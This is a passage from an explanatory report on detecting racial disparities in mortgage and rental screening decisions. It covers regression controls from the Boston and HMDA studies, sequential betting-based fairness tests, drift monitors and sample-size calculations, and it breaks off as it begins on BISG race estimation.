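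The objection journalists repeated most often was that accepted minority borrowers should default less often if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, yet foreclosure rates were similar in white and minority neighborhoods. Browne and Tootell answered with a hypothetical lender that accepts white applicants with up to a 5 percent risk of default but minority applicants only up to 4 percent. If fewer of the minority applicants are very safe, the accepted minority borrowers default slightly more often (2.4 percent) than the accepted white borrowers (2.3 percent), even though the lender discriminates. A landlord who checks for discrimination by comparing how often accepted tenants of different races miss rent could make the same mistake.

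Yezer, Phillips and Trost argued that applicants who learn that the lender is about to refuse them might raise their down payments, so the down payment on file would partly reflect the lender's decision. Browne and Tootell doubted that many applicants could do this, since recent home buyers nationwide had a median of only $1,036 in liquid assets. They also found that the race coefficient hardly changed when they assumed much stronger or much weaker effects of the down payment than the data suggested.

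### Separating the software from the lender

In the 1990s lenders adopted automated underwriting, and by 2018 most applications for government-backed loans went through one of three programs. The most common is Desktop Underwriter, from the mortgage company Fannie Mae. All three programs score the risk of default and are not allowed to use race, or stand-ins for it such as the applicant's neighborhood. The lender's underwriter makes the final decision and often applies stricter rules than the software.

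Bhutta and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, analyzed the confidential HMDA records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Because the records contain both the software's recommendation and the lender's decision, they could run the same regression on each. The regressions are linear, so the table gives gaps in percentage points relative to white applicants. The full controls are credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio in narrow bands, income, loan amount, whether there was a co-applicant, lender, and county and month.

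| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders' refusals, no controls | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders' refusals, given the software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders' refusals, given the recommendation and full controls | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software's negative recommendations, no controls | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Software's negative recommendations, full controls | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

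Lenders who followed the software exactly would still have refused Black applicants far more often than white applicants, mainly because Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average. Among applicants with similar files and the same recommendation, lenders refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often, compared with roughly 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants in the Boston study. The 2-point gap amounts to about 13,500 of the 676,171 Black applications in the sample. The gap for Asian applicants grew after adjustment because the software rated them slightly better than white applicants, but lenders refused them more often. A raw gap near zero therefore does not rule out a difference in treatment.

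Because the software cannot use race, its remaining 1.5-point gap for Black applicants must come from factors it considers but the researchers could not see, such as cash reserves. Lenders may have applied stricter rules to those same factors, so the 2-point gap may not all be discrimination. To test this, Bhutta and colleagues measured the strictness of each of the 100 largest lenders by how often it refused white applicants with a given file. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps. The gap for Black applicants averaged 3.8 points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points at the least strict third. Stricter lenders' government-insured loans also had fewer late payments, even among borrowers with similar credit scores and debts, so their extra caution seems to have had some basis.

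This persuaded Bhutta and colleagues that their estimate of 1 to 2 percentage points overstates the role of discrimination. The late-payment evidence supports them, but the pattern by lender strictness is weaker evidence. As the table of refusal chances showed, a bias that multiplies the odds of refusal by a constant factor adds more percentage points where refusals are more common. Lenders would therefore produce a similar pattern even if they all multiplied the odds by the same factor.

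Their other results are mixed. Unexplained gaps were no larger in markets with less competition, and the gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger at online "fintech" lenders, where applicants have less contact with staff. However, lenders often justified the unexplained refusals by citing incomplete applications or information they could not verify. In a survey of people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were far more likely than white borrowers to report processing delays that made them redo paperwork. Some applications may be incomplete because lenders gave the applicants less help.

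### Two opposite errors

Leaving out a factor that legitimately affects the decision can make a regression show a gap between groups that are treated the same. In the first drift example, there is no discrimination and only the applicant mix changed. An analyst who does not know which files are strong still gets a group coefficient of 0.21 at launch and 0.62 later, and the later figure is close to the Boston study's.

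Studies that use older mortgage records are prone to this error. *Persistent Racial Disparities in U.S. Home Mortgage Lending* (2025) reports strong evidence of potential bias after matching applications from 2007 to 2016 on income, loan amount, location and other factors, but HMDA records for those years contain no credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues found that the data available before 2018 explain little of the gap in refusals, whereas the confidential records explain more than three-quarters of the gap between Black and white applicants. They make the same criticism of research summarized in NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*. That research found that in-person lenders refused minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable applicants between 2009 and 2015, while algorithmic lenders did not.

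Bhutta and colleagues knew that the software they studied could not use race or neighborhood, so they could treat the racial gap that remained in its results as a sign of missing data. A company monitoring a vendor's screening model cannot easily use the same check, because it does not yet know whether the model contains a proxy for race, such as neighborhood. A remaining gap could come from such a proxy or from missing data.

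The opposite error is to control for a variable that itself reflects the lender's decision. The Boston survey asked lenders whether each applicant's credit history had met their guidelines, and some critics added the answer to the regression, which shrank the race coefficient. Browne and Tootell objected that this "amounts to putting the dependent variable on the right-hand side," because the lenders answered after the decision, when they already knew whom they had refused. The answers depended on down payments and debts as well as credit history, and applicants with almost no credit problems "failed" the guidelines if the lender had turned them down.

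In their Boston study, Munnell and colleagues controlled for whether a mortgage insurer had refused the applicant, because they did not want to blame lenders for insurers' decisions. But insurers also refused minority applicants more often than white applicants with similar files, although this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the racial makeup of the neighborhood. The control could therefore have masked discrimination that affected who got a mortgage, but dropping it barely changed the race coefficient. The file can also reflect the lender's own behavior. If loan officers coach white applicants to explain a late payment or document extra income, those applicants end up with stronger files, and a regression treats the difference as legitimate. No analysis of finished applications alone, including the Boston study, can detect this.

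The software's recommendation is another such control. Holding it constant shows what the lender added but hides any harm the software itself does. Bhutta and colleagues say they measured only disparate treatment. They also note that lenders' extra requirements may fall harder on minority applicants and may not be fully justified where the government bears most of the risk of default.

The right controls therefore depend on the question. To find out whether staff treat similar files alike, the analyst should include everything that staff legitimately consider. To find out whether a rule causes unjustified harm, the analyst has to leave that rule out of the controls and examine its justification separately. Adding the controls in stages and reporting every result, as in the table above, lets readers see which control shrinks the gap and ask whether it belongs in the regression.

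### Re-estimating the gap every quarter

The property company can run the same regression on its own decisions each quarter, without waiting for public records. It would need an estimate of each applicant's race, for example from BISG. The table shows the results a linear regression would give in the drift example. Group B's share of strong files falls from 60 to 50 to 40 percent, after which the vendor retrains the model to use postcode.

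| | Raw gap | Gap after controlling for kind of file | Gap after controlling for kind of file and postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5 points | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Later | 15 points | 0 | 0 |
| After retraining | 25 points | 10 points | 0 |

While the applicant mix drifts, the raw gap triples and the adjusted gap stays at zero. The model still treats similar files alike, but the company should check whether refusing so many weak files is justified. After retraining, the adjusted gap jumps to 10 points, and the company should examine the model. A logistic regression for that quarter would give a group coefficient of 0.54, which corresponds to a rise in the chance of refusal from 20 to 30 percent for strong files and from 70 to 80 percent for weak ones. Controlling for postcode as well would hide the jump, as it did in the earlier decomposition.

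The company should re-estimate every coefficient each quarter, not just the one for group membership. Suppose the vendor does not retrain the model, but demand rises and the company cuts the approval rate for weak files from 30 to 10 percent in both groups. Group A's approval rate falls to 59 percent and Group B's to 38 percent, a gap of 21 points. Using the launch coefficients, the company would predict a gap of only 15 points and mistake the other 6 for unequal treatment. If it re-estimates the effect of a weak file, the adjusted gap is zero again.

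The list of controls should stay fixed. Browne and Tootell warned that a finding of discrimination leads people to look for other explanations, and that they may accept any variable that shrinks the race effect without asking why it should matter. A company with an awkward result has an even stronger motive to do this. If it has to change the list, for instance because a credit bureau stops reporting an item, it can run the regression with both the old and new lists on the same quarter's records, as it would when changing test panels.

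Quarterly estimates are also noisy. With 400 applicants from Group A and 200 from Group B, the adjusted gap has a standard error of about 4 points. The 10-point jump after retraining would probably be detectable, but a gap of 2 points, like the one in the national mortgage data, would not. Bhutta and colleagues could measure that gap precisely only because they had millions of applications.

If leasing staff can override the model, the company should run one regression on the model's recommendations and another on the final decisions. In the mortgage data, the lender's decision differed from the software's recommendation for 15 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. Among applicants with similar files, lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants whom the software had recommended and to approve white applicants whom it had not. Running test cases through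 the model alone would not reveal this kind of disparity.

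## Continuous statistical tests on live decisions

If a model decides on applications every day but the company measures disparities only once a quarter, a change can go unnoticed for three months. Software can check decisions as they are made, but each extra check raises the risk of mistaking chance variation for discrimination.

### Windows and thresholds

Monitoring systems usually calculate a disparity measure, such as the gap in approval rates, over a window of recent decisions, compare it with a baseline and raise an alarm if the difference passes a threshold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitoring tool. It recalculates its bias measures for each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert when the window's confidence interval, the range of values consistent with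 the data, falls outside an allowed range.

Suppose the property company receives 400 applications from Group A and 200 from Group B each quarter, and its model approves 65 percent of Group A and 60 percent of Group B. The table gives the chance that any one window raises a false alarm while the true gap stays at 5 points. It also gives the delay before an alarm if the gap suddenly widens to 20 points, assuming that applications arrive evenly and ignoring random variation.

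| Window | False alarm, 10-point threshold | Delay, 10-point threshold | False alarm, 15-point threshold | Delay, 15-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 25% | 10 days | 8% | 20 days |
| One quarter | 12% | 1 month | 1% | 2 months |
| One year | 1% | 4 months | almost never | 8 months |

A quarterly window with a 15-point threshold gives as few false alarms as a yearly window with a 10-point threshold, and it detects the jump twice as fast. But if the gap settled at 12 points, the quarterly window would fail to raise an alarm about three times out of four, while the yearly window would usually raise one.

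The choice of baseline also matters. In the earlier example, the Black approval rate fell from 61 to 54 percent over two years, but no quarter was more than about a point worse than the one before, so a company that only compared consecutive quarters would never have seen an alarming change.

Short windows also contain few people from small groups. Narla's test data for a criminal risk model included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The largest gap in error rates between any two groups was 1.000, the maximum possible. It fell to 0.296 when Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 records.

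A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up small excesses across windows instead of judging each window alone. Narla's version adds the part of any gap above 11 points to a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes 10 points. A steady gap of 13 points adds 2 points per check and triggers an alarm at the sixth check, while a gap of 25 points triggers one at the first.

Narla tried this on 21 combinations of model and dataset, first adjusting each model to shrink its gap and then simulating a gradual return of part of the gap. The monitor flagged nine models within two checks because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five others seven or eight checks after their gaps began to return. It never flagged the remaining seven, including one whose gap peaked near 13 points, because too little excess had built up before the simulation ended. Narla fixed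 the size of every shift in advance, so the experiment shows how the rule behaves but not how reliable it would be on live data.

### Why repeated ordinary tests fail

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst tests the data once, after collecting a number of cases chosen beforehand. At the 5 percent level, a fair model then fails one time in twenty. If the analyst adds each month's decisions to the earlier ones and tests the total every time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent after five tests and 19 percent after ten. Testing each month's decisions separately raises the chance to 23 percent after five tests and 40 percent after ten. Pooling produces fewer false alarms because successive tests share most of their data.

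The risk of wrongly rejecting a fair model grows for as long as the analyst keeps testing. As decisions accumulate, the model's measured gap shrinks towards zero, but so does its standard error. The ratio between them keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed limit, so an analyst who tests for long enough can reject any fair model.

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared an ordinary method with a sequential one by simulating up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes with a true success rate of 60 percent. Each method calculated a lower bound for the success rate that was supposed to have at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding 60 percent. Both methods stayed within that limit when the researchers checked the bound once. When they rechecked it as data arrived, the ordinary method's error rate quickly rose above 10 percent, while the sequential method's did not.

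The standard remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent among all the looks. An analyst who plans to keep looking indefinitely could allow 2.5 percent for the first look and halve the allowance each time. By the tenth look only 0.005 percent is left, and the gap has to exceed about four standard errors instead of two. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the bounds from this halving rule did not tighten as data accumulated. A rule that used up the allowance more slowly did better, but the sequential method still gave tighter bounds at every sample size they considered. The corrections treat each look as a separate test, although the looks share much of the same data.

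### Testing fairness by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) replaces the ordinary statistical test with a game. A skeptic who suspects the model is unfair starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on successive pairs of decisions, one for the next applicant from Group A and one for the next from Group B. Unlike the applicants in a paired test, these are real people whose files may differ.

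Before seeing each pair, the skeptic chooses a stake *λ* between −1 and 1. The decisions then change the skeptic's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (a − b)]

Here *a* is 1 if the model approved the Group A applicant and 0 if it refused, and *b* is the same for the Group B applicant. With a stake of 0.3, wealth grows by 30 percent if the model approves only the Group A applicant and falls by 30 percent if it approves only the Group B applicant. Wealth stays the same if both get the same answer.

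If the model approves both groups at the same rate *p*, a gain and a loss are equally likely, because each has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The average multiplier is therefore 1 whatever stakes the skeptic chooses, since the skeptic must choose them before seeing the decisions.

This limits how often the skeptic can become rich when the model is fair. Suppose the skeptic stops playing once wealth reaches 20. Stopping a fair game does not change its average, so average wealth after any number of pairs is still 1. Let *q* be the probability that wealth has reached 20 by then. Those cases contribute at least 20*q* to the average, and the other cases contribute at least zero because wealth is never negative. So 20*q* is at most 1, and *q* is at most 5 percent. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however many pairs the skeptic plays. The analyst can therefore check after every decision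 and reject fairness when wealth reaches 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5 percent.

Now suppose the model approves 65 percent of Group A and 50 percent of Group B. It approves only the Group A applicant in 0.65 × 0.50, or 32.5 percent, of pairs, and only the Group B applicant in 0.35 × 0.50, or 17.5 percent. Because wealth multiplies, its typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier:

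0.325 × ln(1.3) + 0.175 × ln(0.7) = 0.0229 per pair

Wealth passes 20 when these logarithms add up to ln(20), which is 3.00. That takes about 130 pairs on average, or two months of applications at the property company.

The stake has a large effect on the speed of the test:

| Stake | Average number of pairs to reach a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 240 |
| 0.3 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 290 |
| 0.6 | wealth tends to shrink |

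A skeptic who bets 0.6 goes broke despite being right about the model, because the gains are more frequent but too small to make up for the losses. The best stake depends on the approval rates, which nobody knows in advance. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair based on the results so far, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative stake is a bet that the model favors Group B. Learning the right stake uses up some pairs, so the practical test is slower than the table suggests.

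Applicants rarely arrive in pairs with one from each group. If several people from one group apply before anyone from the other, the test uses the average of the model's decisions for them. Suppose the model approves one of two Group A applicants and then refuses a Group B applicant. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so a stake of 0.3 increases wealth by 15 percent. With more than two groups, the skeptic plays several games at once. Five groups require four games, each comparing two adjacent groups in a list, and the threshold rises from 20 to 80 to keep the overall false-alarm risk at 5 percent.

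Chugg and colleagues add a last step for audits that have to end. The analyst draws one random number between 0 and 1 and rejects the hypothesis of fairness if the final wealth is at least 20 times that number. A final wealth of 8 gives a 40 percent chance of rejection, and the total false-alarm risk remains 5 percent. A company would struggle to defend a verdict that depended on a random draw, and it doesn't need this step if it intends to keep monitoring.

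### Drift and permitted gaps

The betting test needs no changes when approval rates shift over time. It tests the hypothesis that the two groups' rates are equal at every moment, so the rates can rise and fall together without violating it. If they separate and stay apart, the skeptic's wealth eventually grows. Chugg and colleagues do not guarantee an alarm for a gap that opens and then closes, though in practice a gap that lasts long enough will trigger one.

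A long fair period can slow the test down. Suppose the skeptic always bets 0.3 and the model approves 65 percent of both groups for the first 200 pairs. Typical wealth falls to about 0.014, because losses outweigh gains when they are equally frequent. If Group B's approval rate then drops to 50 percent, wealth takes about 320 more pairs to reach 20, instead of the 130 it would take without the fair period. The adjustable stake reduces this problem because it stays near zero while the groups' approval rates are equal. The proof of Chugg and colleagues' guarantee still allows a delay as long as the fair period.

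The company can limit the delay by restarting the test from a wealth of 1 every year and after every model update. Each restart carries its own 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more thorough version that starts a new test with every observation and raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects. With so many tests running, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the method guarantees a minimum average number of observations before the first one. At the 5 percent level, that minimum is only 20. To raise it to 20,000, each test would need a wealth threshold of 20,000.

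Exact equality is often the wrong standard. The property company's model had a 5-point gap at launch, and a test for any gap would eventually reject equality. To permit a gap of up to 5 points, the skeptic splits the starting wealth between two games. In the first, the skeptic bets that Group A's approval rate is more than 5 points above Group B's, and the multiplier is 1 + *λ* × (*a* − *b* − 0.05). In the second, the skeptic makes the same bet in the opposite direction. The analyst rejects if the wealth in either game reaches 40 times its starting amount.

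The tolerance makes the test slower. For approval rates of 65 and 50 percent, the best stake is now about 0.2, and an alarm takes about 360 pairs instead of 130, because only 10 points of the gap count toward an alarm and the threshold has doubled. As the true gap approaches the permitted one, the number of pairs needed grows without limit.

### How the betting test performed

Chugg and colleagues compared their test with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. They used two models whose predictions differed between groups of people with the same real outcome. The gap was 3.4 points between people with and without university education in credit card records, and 9 points between people with and without eyesight problems in census records. They made a fair version of each model by adding the gap to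 the lower group's predictions, so any rejection of that version was a false alarm. They ran each test 300 times at every significance level they tried.

Repeating the permutation test on each new batch without a correction raised the false-alarm rate far above the stated level. The uncorrected test was occasionally faster than the betting test, but only with a very high false-alarm rate. With the halving correction, the permutation test kept false alarms down but usually took longer to detect the unfair model. The betting test stayed within its stated false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest at any given rate.

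The researchers also simulated a sudden change on the census data by switching from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. Even with the correction, the permutation test sometimes exceeded its false-alarm limit, while the betting test did not. In a third dataset, of synthetic insurance records, they oversampled some regions and weighted the cases to compensate. Detection took longer, but the false-alarm guarantee still held. This weighting is useful to a company whose staff review only some of its files, provided it knows how likely each file was to be chosen.

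The results are fairly convincing evidence that the betting test improves on repeated ordinary tests, which is the comparison the researchers wanted to make. They did not compare it with other sequential tests, and they used stored data.

### Confirming that a gap is small

The betting test can reject fairness but never confirm it, since a wealth below 20 may only mean that few people have applied. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents an audit that can find either a violation or compliance. An outside auditor gives a model stored cases one at a time and compares how probable its answers would be if the gap were at most 5 points and if it were larger. The auditor declares a violation if the answers are at least 16 times as probable under the larger gap, and compliance if they are about five times as probable under the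 smaller one. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, the audit is inconclusive.

One of the models predicted whether Californians had high incomes, and the share it classed as high earners was 9.2 percentage points larger for one sex than the other. The audit used 2,349 cases on average. It found the violation in 15 of 20 runs and was inconclusive in the rest. For a similar model with a gap of 17.2 points, the audit needed only 191 cases on average and found the violation every time.

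The audit often reached no conclusion when the gap was close to the limit. When the researchers compared the sexes only among people who really had high incomes, two models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, above the 5-point limit, but 16 and 14 of the 20 runs, respectively, were inconclusive. In another comparison, the audit wrongly reported a violation in 2 of 20 runs for a model with a gap of less than one point. The researchers adapted their stopping thresholds from a classical test and do not claim exact limits on the error rates, so this audit offers weaker protection against false alarms than the betting test.

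When the auditor could see the first model's raw scores, the average number of cases fell from 2,349 to 708. But in that setup the auditor measured the gap in average scores, which may differ from the gap in decisions.

### Running estimates of a disparity

Other monitors report an estimate instead of a verdict. Those in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) give an updated range for the disparity after every decision. In the paper's example of a bank making loans, each update took less than a millisecond, so computing time is no obstacle to checking every decision. The method assumes that the probabilities behind the decisions do not change, which makes it a poor fit for an applicant pool that changes over time.

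The ranges can come with either a 95 percent chance that the range at any particular moment is right or a stronger guarantee, a 95 percent chance that all the ranges, past and future, are right. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) points out that a monitor with only the weaker guarantee will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs forever. A company that acts on whichever day looks worst needs the stronger guarantee, even though its ranges are wider.

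Cano and colleagues also distinguish between average fairness since launch and current fairness. After 1,000 decisions, one more decision can move an average approval rate by at most a tenth of a point. If the property company's model had no gap for eight quarters and a 15-point gap in the ninth, the average gap since launch would be only 1.7 points. A dashboard should therefore show the gap over a recent period beside the average since launch.

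No monitor can predict a system's long-run average without assumptions about how the system changes. Cano and colleagues prove this with a coin that always lands tails until some unknown moment and always lands heads afterwards. While it is still landing tails, no amount of data can show whether it will ever switch.

### What a difference in averages cannot explain

When the skeptic's wealth reaches 20, the company has strong evidence that the groups' approval rates differ, but it doesn't know why. In the first drift example, the skeptic's wealth would have grown large even though only the applicant mix had changed. The test can also miss discrimination that cancels out in the overall approval rates, so the skeptic would have gained nothing by betting against the landlord's model that kept families off the upper floors.

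Restricting the test to one kind of file helps with both problems. In the postcode example, the retrained model approved 65 percent of Group A and 40 percent of Group B. With the best stake, a test of all applicants that began on the day of the retraining would reach 20 after about 50 pairs. A test restricted to strong files, where approval rates were 80 and 70 percent, would need about 225 pairs. Only 80 strong files arrive from Group B each quarter, so that would take more than eight months. However, an alarm from the restricted test would mean that the model treats similar files differently, which the broad test cannot establish.

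*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) extends the betting approach to test whether two variables are still related once a third is held fixed. One application is to check whether a model's predictions still depend on group among people with the same real outcome, a standard known as equalized odds. The test can in principle detect differences that leave the averages equal, such as scores that are more spread out for one group. Earlier sequential tests of this kind assumed that the analyst knew exactly how one of the two variables depended on the third. The new method estimates the necessary relationships as data arrive, which is closer to what a company could do.

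### Monitors that ignore harmless shifts

Many monitors test for changes in a model's inputs or errors rather than for disparities. A monitor that alerts users to every change in the applicant pool soon annoys them, so Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to adapt to mild shifts and raise an alarm only for harmful ones.

WATCH uses conformal prediction to rank the model's error on each new case among its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to take any rank, so a skeptic who bets on unusual ranks wins nothing in the long run. If the model has started making larger errors, they cluster at one end of the ranking and the skeptic's wealth grows.

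WATCH introduces a way to adjust for changes in inputs. If a hospital starts seeing younger patients, for example, WATCH gives earlier young patients more weight in the ranking, so it compares new cases with similar old ones. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If both monitors raise alarms, the new inputs are probably too unfamiliar for the reweighting to work. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

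Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a medical spending survey, changing the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases without making the predictions less reliable. A standard conformal monitor raised needless alarms, but WATCH did not. When they instead changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, WATCH raised an alarm after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test at the same false-alarm rate. The averages were 190 and 603 cases on a second dataset, and 173 and 803 on a third. The first versions of the paper left out the assumption, required by its theory, that a shift may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The researchers have since corrected this and report that the experiments are unaffected.

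WATCH is a poor tool for finding disparities because it is designed not to raise an alarm when it can adapt to a change in the mix of cases, even if a disparity is growing. In the first drift example, WATCH would probably have adapted to the new mix of files while the adverse impact ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.77. A company could run a copy for each group to check whether predictions are getting worse for one of them, but it would still need a separate test of approval rates. WATCH also requires the outcome of each case.

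### Missing outcomes and feedback

A test of approval rates can use the decision on every applicant as soon as it is made, though it may depend on guesses about applicants' race. Testing a model's errors is much harder because a landlord sees rent payments only from the people it accepted.

Suppose 40 percent of refused Group B applicants would have paid their rent, and a new rent guarantee program raises that share to 80 percent. The model is now wrong about most of them, but payment records cover only accepted tenants. Those tenants pay as they did before, so a monitor of payment errors detects no change.

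The model's decisions can also change the outcomes the company does see. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a hypothetical model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust the model schedule follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, which keeps some of them from returning. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would have returned and follow-up prevents half of those returns, only 20 return, and an accurate prediction looks too high. A landlord creates the same problem by asking applicants with low scores for a guarantor. If those applicants then pay their rent reliably, the low scores look mistaken.

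One solution is for the property company to accept a random one in ten of the applicants its model would refuse, and count each of them ten times. If the model would refuse 200 people in a quarter, the company accepts 20 of them. If 16 pay their rent, it estimates that 160 of the 200 would have paid. The margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points either way, and the company loses rent on the tenants who don't pay.

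Without randomization, the analyst can estimate how likely each person was to receive each treatment and weight the cases accordingly. This requires that every kind of person had some chance of each treatment, and that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A strict cut-off violates the first condition because nobody below it is accepted, so there are no accepted cases in that group to weight.

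Feng and colleagues simulated six monitoring procedures that accounted for the effect of clinicians' decisions, and a naive one that did not. Each of the six paired one of three standards with one of two data sources, ordinary practice or randomized treatment. The standards were the share of predictions that came true overall, the same share within each subgroup, and whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any subgroup. In twelve scenarios, they made the model less accurate partway through, varying who was affected and by how much.

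The naive procedure detected the change fastest when it affected all patients, but was among the slowest in some of the other situations. Of the six procedures that made the correction, those that checked for extreme predictions in any subgroup consistently detected the change best. Randomizing treatment helped only when the change affected patients who got a follow-up, which clinicians in ordinary practice scheduled less often, and it slowed detection when the change affected patients without one.

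Tracking the share of correct predictions within each subgroup did not always work better than tracking the overall share, however. Which worked better depended on how widespread the change was and whether it stayed within a subgroup the researchers had defined. The results are also hard to apply to tenant screening. In the simulation, the hospital learned what happened to every patient, whichever treatment they received, but landlords have no payment records for applicants they reject, and no choice of standard can supply them. Most landlords can monitor only approval rates and scores for all applicants.

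Even approval rates can be misleading once applicants respond to the model. Feng and colleagues note that patients may leave or join a hospital system because of how its algorithm performs, and renters can respond in the same way. In the first drift example, 40 of every 100 Group B applicants have strong files and 60 have weak ones, and by the end the model approves 50 of the 100. If word spreads and half of those with weak files stop applying, the model approves 41 of the remaining 70, or 59 percent. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.90, although fewer Group B renters get an apartment. The company can catch this by tracking the number of applications from each group as well as the share it approves.

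## How small a disparity each method can detect

The number of applications a company receives also limits how small a gap it can detect. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists. Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power at a two-sided 5 percent significance level. Such a test misses a real disparity of the chosen size one time in five.

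### Pairs of applications

In a paired test, the number of pairs needed depends on how often the two versions get different answers. Connor published the usual formula for McNemar's test in 1987, and the online *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* still uses it:

n = [z₁ × √d + z₂ × √(d − g²)]² / g²

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *g* is the gap (the true net measure) the company wants to detect, and *d* is the share of pairs that disagree. The constants *z*₁ = 1.96 and *z*₂ = 0.84 are points on the bell curve. A fair model's result lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero 5 percent of the time, and 80 percent of a bell curve lies below 0.84 standard deviations above its mean.

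To detect a 5-point gap (*g* = 0.05) when 30 percent of pairs disagree (*d* = 0.30), the company needs about 940 pairs. Disagreement is about that common in tests of people. In HUD's 2012 rental study, agents showed the Black and white testers different numbers of apartments on about a third of visits.

If a model instead gives the same answer to the same file every time and reacts to nothing in the test except the signal of race, only the real effect makes pairs disagree. Then *d* is also 0.05, and about 155 pairs are enough. This figure can be roughly checked with coin tosses. Six tosses all land the same way about 3 percent of the time, and five do so about 6 percent of the time, so the company needs six disagreements in one direction to pass the 5 percent level. With 155 pairs, it will see at least six about 79 percent of the time.

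At the other extreme, the two answers in a pair may be independent. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on medical tests, gives the share of pairs that disagree in that case as *p* + *q* − 2*pq*, where *p* and *q* are the two success rates. For rates of 60 and 55 percent, the share is 49 percent and the company needs about 1,540 pairs, so pairing is no better than comparing two groups of unrelated people.

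Nobody knows the disagreement share before the test starts. A company testing a model can estimate it by running a small batch first, which costs almost nothing. A fair housing group that sends people has to guess, and if it guessed 20 percent when the true share was 30 percent, it would have a third fewer pairs than it needs.

The choice of statistical analysis also affects power. Oh and Yinger warn that an analyst who ignores the circumstances two testers share will overstate the uncertainty. With 940 pairs, treating the two halves as separate groups would cut the chance of detecting a 5-point gap from 80 to 59 percent. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that two common conservative versions of McNemar's test, the exact conditional test and the one with a continuity correction, have considerably less power than the others. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three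 or more versions of a file, and the Stuart–Maxwell test covers outcomes with several categories, such as the reasons a model gives for a refusal.

### Live decisions

Two groups of real applicants share no files, so the company needs more data. The formula for each group, when the groups are equally large, is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here *n* is the number of decisions per group, *p* and *q* are the two approval rates, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the same as before. Detecting a difference between 60 and 55 percent approval takes about 1,530 decisions per group.

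Groups are seldom equally large. If one group supplies a share *s* of applications and the other a share *t*, the total number of decisions needed is:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p)/s + q(1 − q)/t] / (p − q)²

If the group with the lower rate is a tenth of applicants, the company needs about 8,600 applicants in total. At 500 applications a month, that takes 17 months, and in that time about 43 people in the smaller group will have been denied an apartment because of the gap. Even with unlimited applicants from the larger group, the company would need about 780 from the smaller one.

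The table gives approximate figures for three gaps. The live decisions assume that the model approves 60 percent of the better-off group.

| Gap | Pairs, if 30% disagree | Pairs, if only the real effect causes disagreement | Live decisions per group, equal groups | Live decisions in all, if one group is a tenth | Time at 500 applications a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 230 | 76 | 385 | 2,170 | 4 months |
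| 5 points | 940 | 155 | 1,530 | 8,600 | 17 months |
| 2 points | 5,900 | 390 | 9,500 | 53,000 | almost 9 years |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, except in the column for models that react only to the signal, where the number doubles. A company could run the paired test for a 2-point gap in an afternoon, but collecting enough live decisions to detect the same gap would take longer than several versions of the model stay in use. The two tests measure different things, however, and the paired test would miss the effect of any field it leaves unchanged.

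With one quarter's decisions at the property company, covering 400 Group A and 200 Group B applicants, a test has 80 percent power only for gaps of about 12 percentage points or more. With a full year's decisions, it has the same power for gaps of about 6 points or more.

Scores contain more information than decisions. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift that lowers approval from 60 to 55 percent at a fixed cut-off moves the average score by 0.13 standard deviations. Comparing average scores can then detect the shift with about 960 people per group, instead of the 1,530 needed when comparing approval rates. A regression can also help a little by removing variation that the controls explain. In the drift example, controlling for the kind of file cuts the number of applications needed by about a fifth.

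### Estimating race from a name and an address

These calculations assume that the company knows each applicant's group. When it does not, the usual substitute is BISG, which combines two census tables in four steps:

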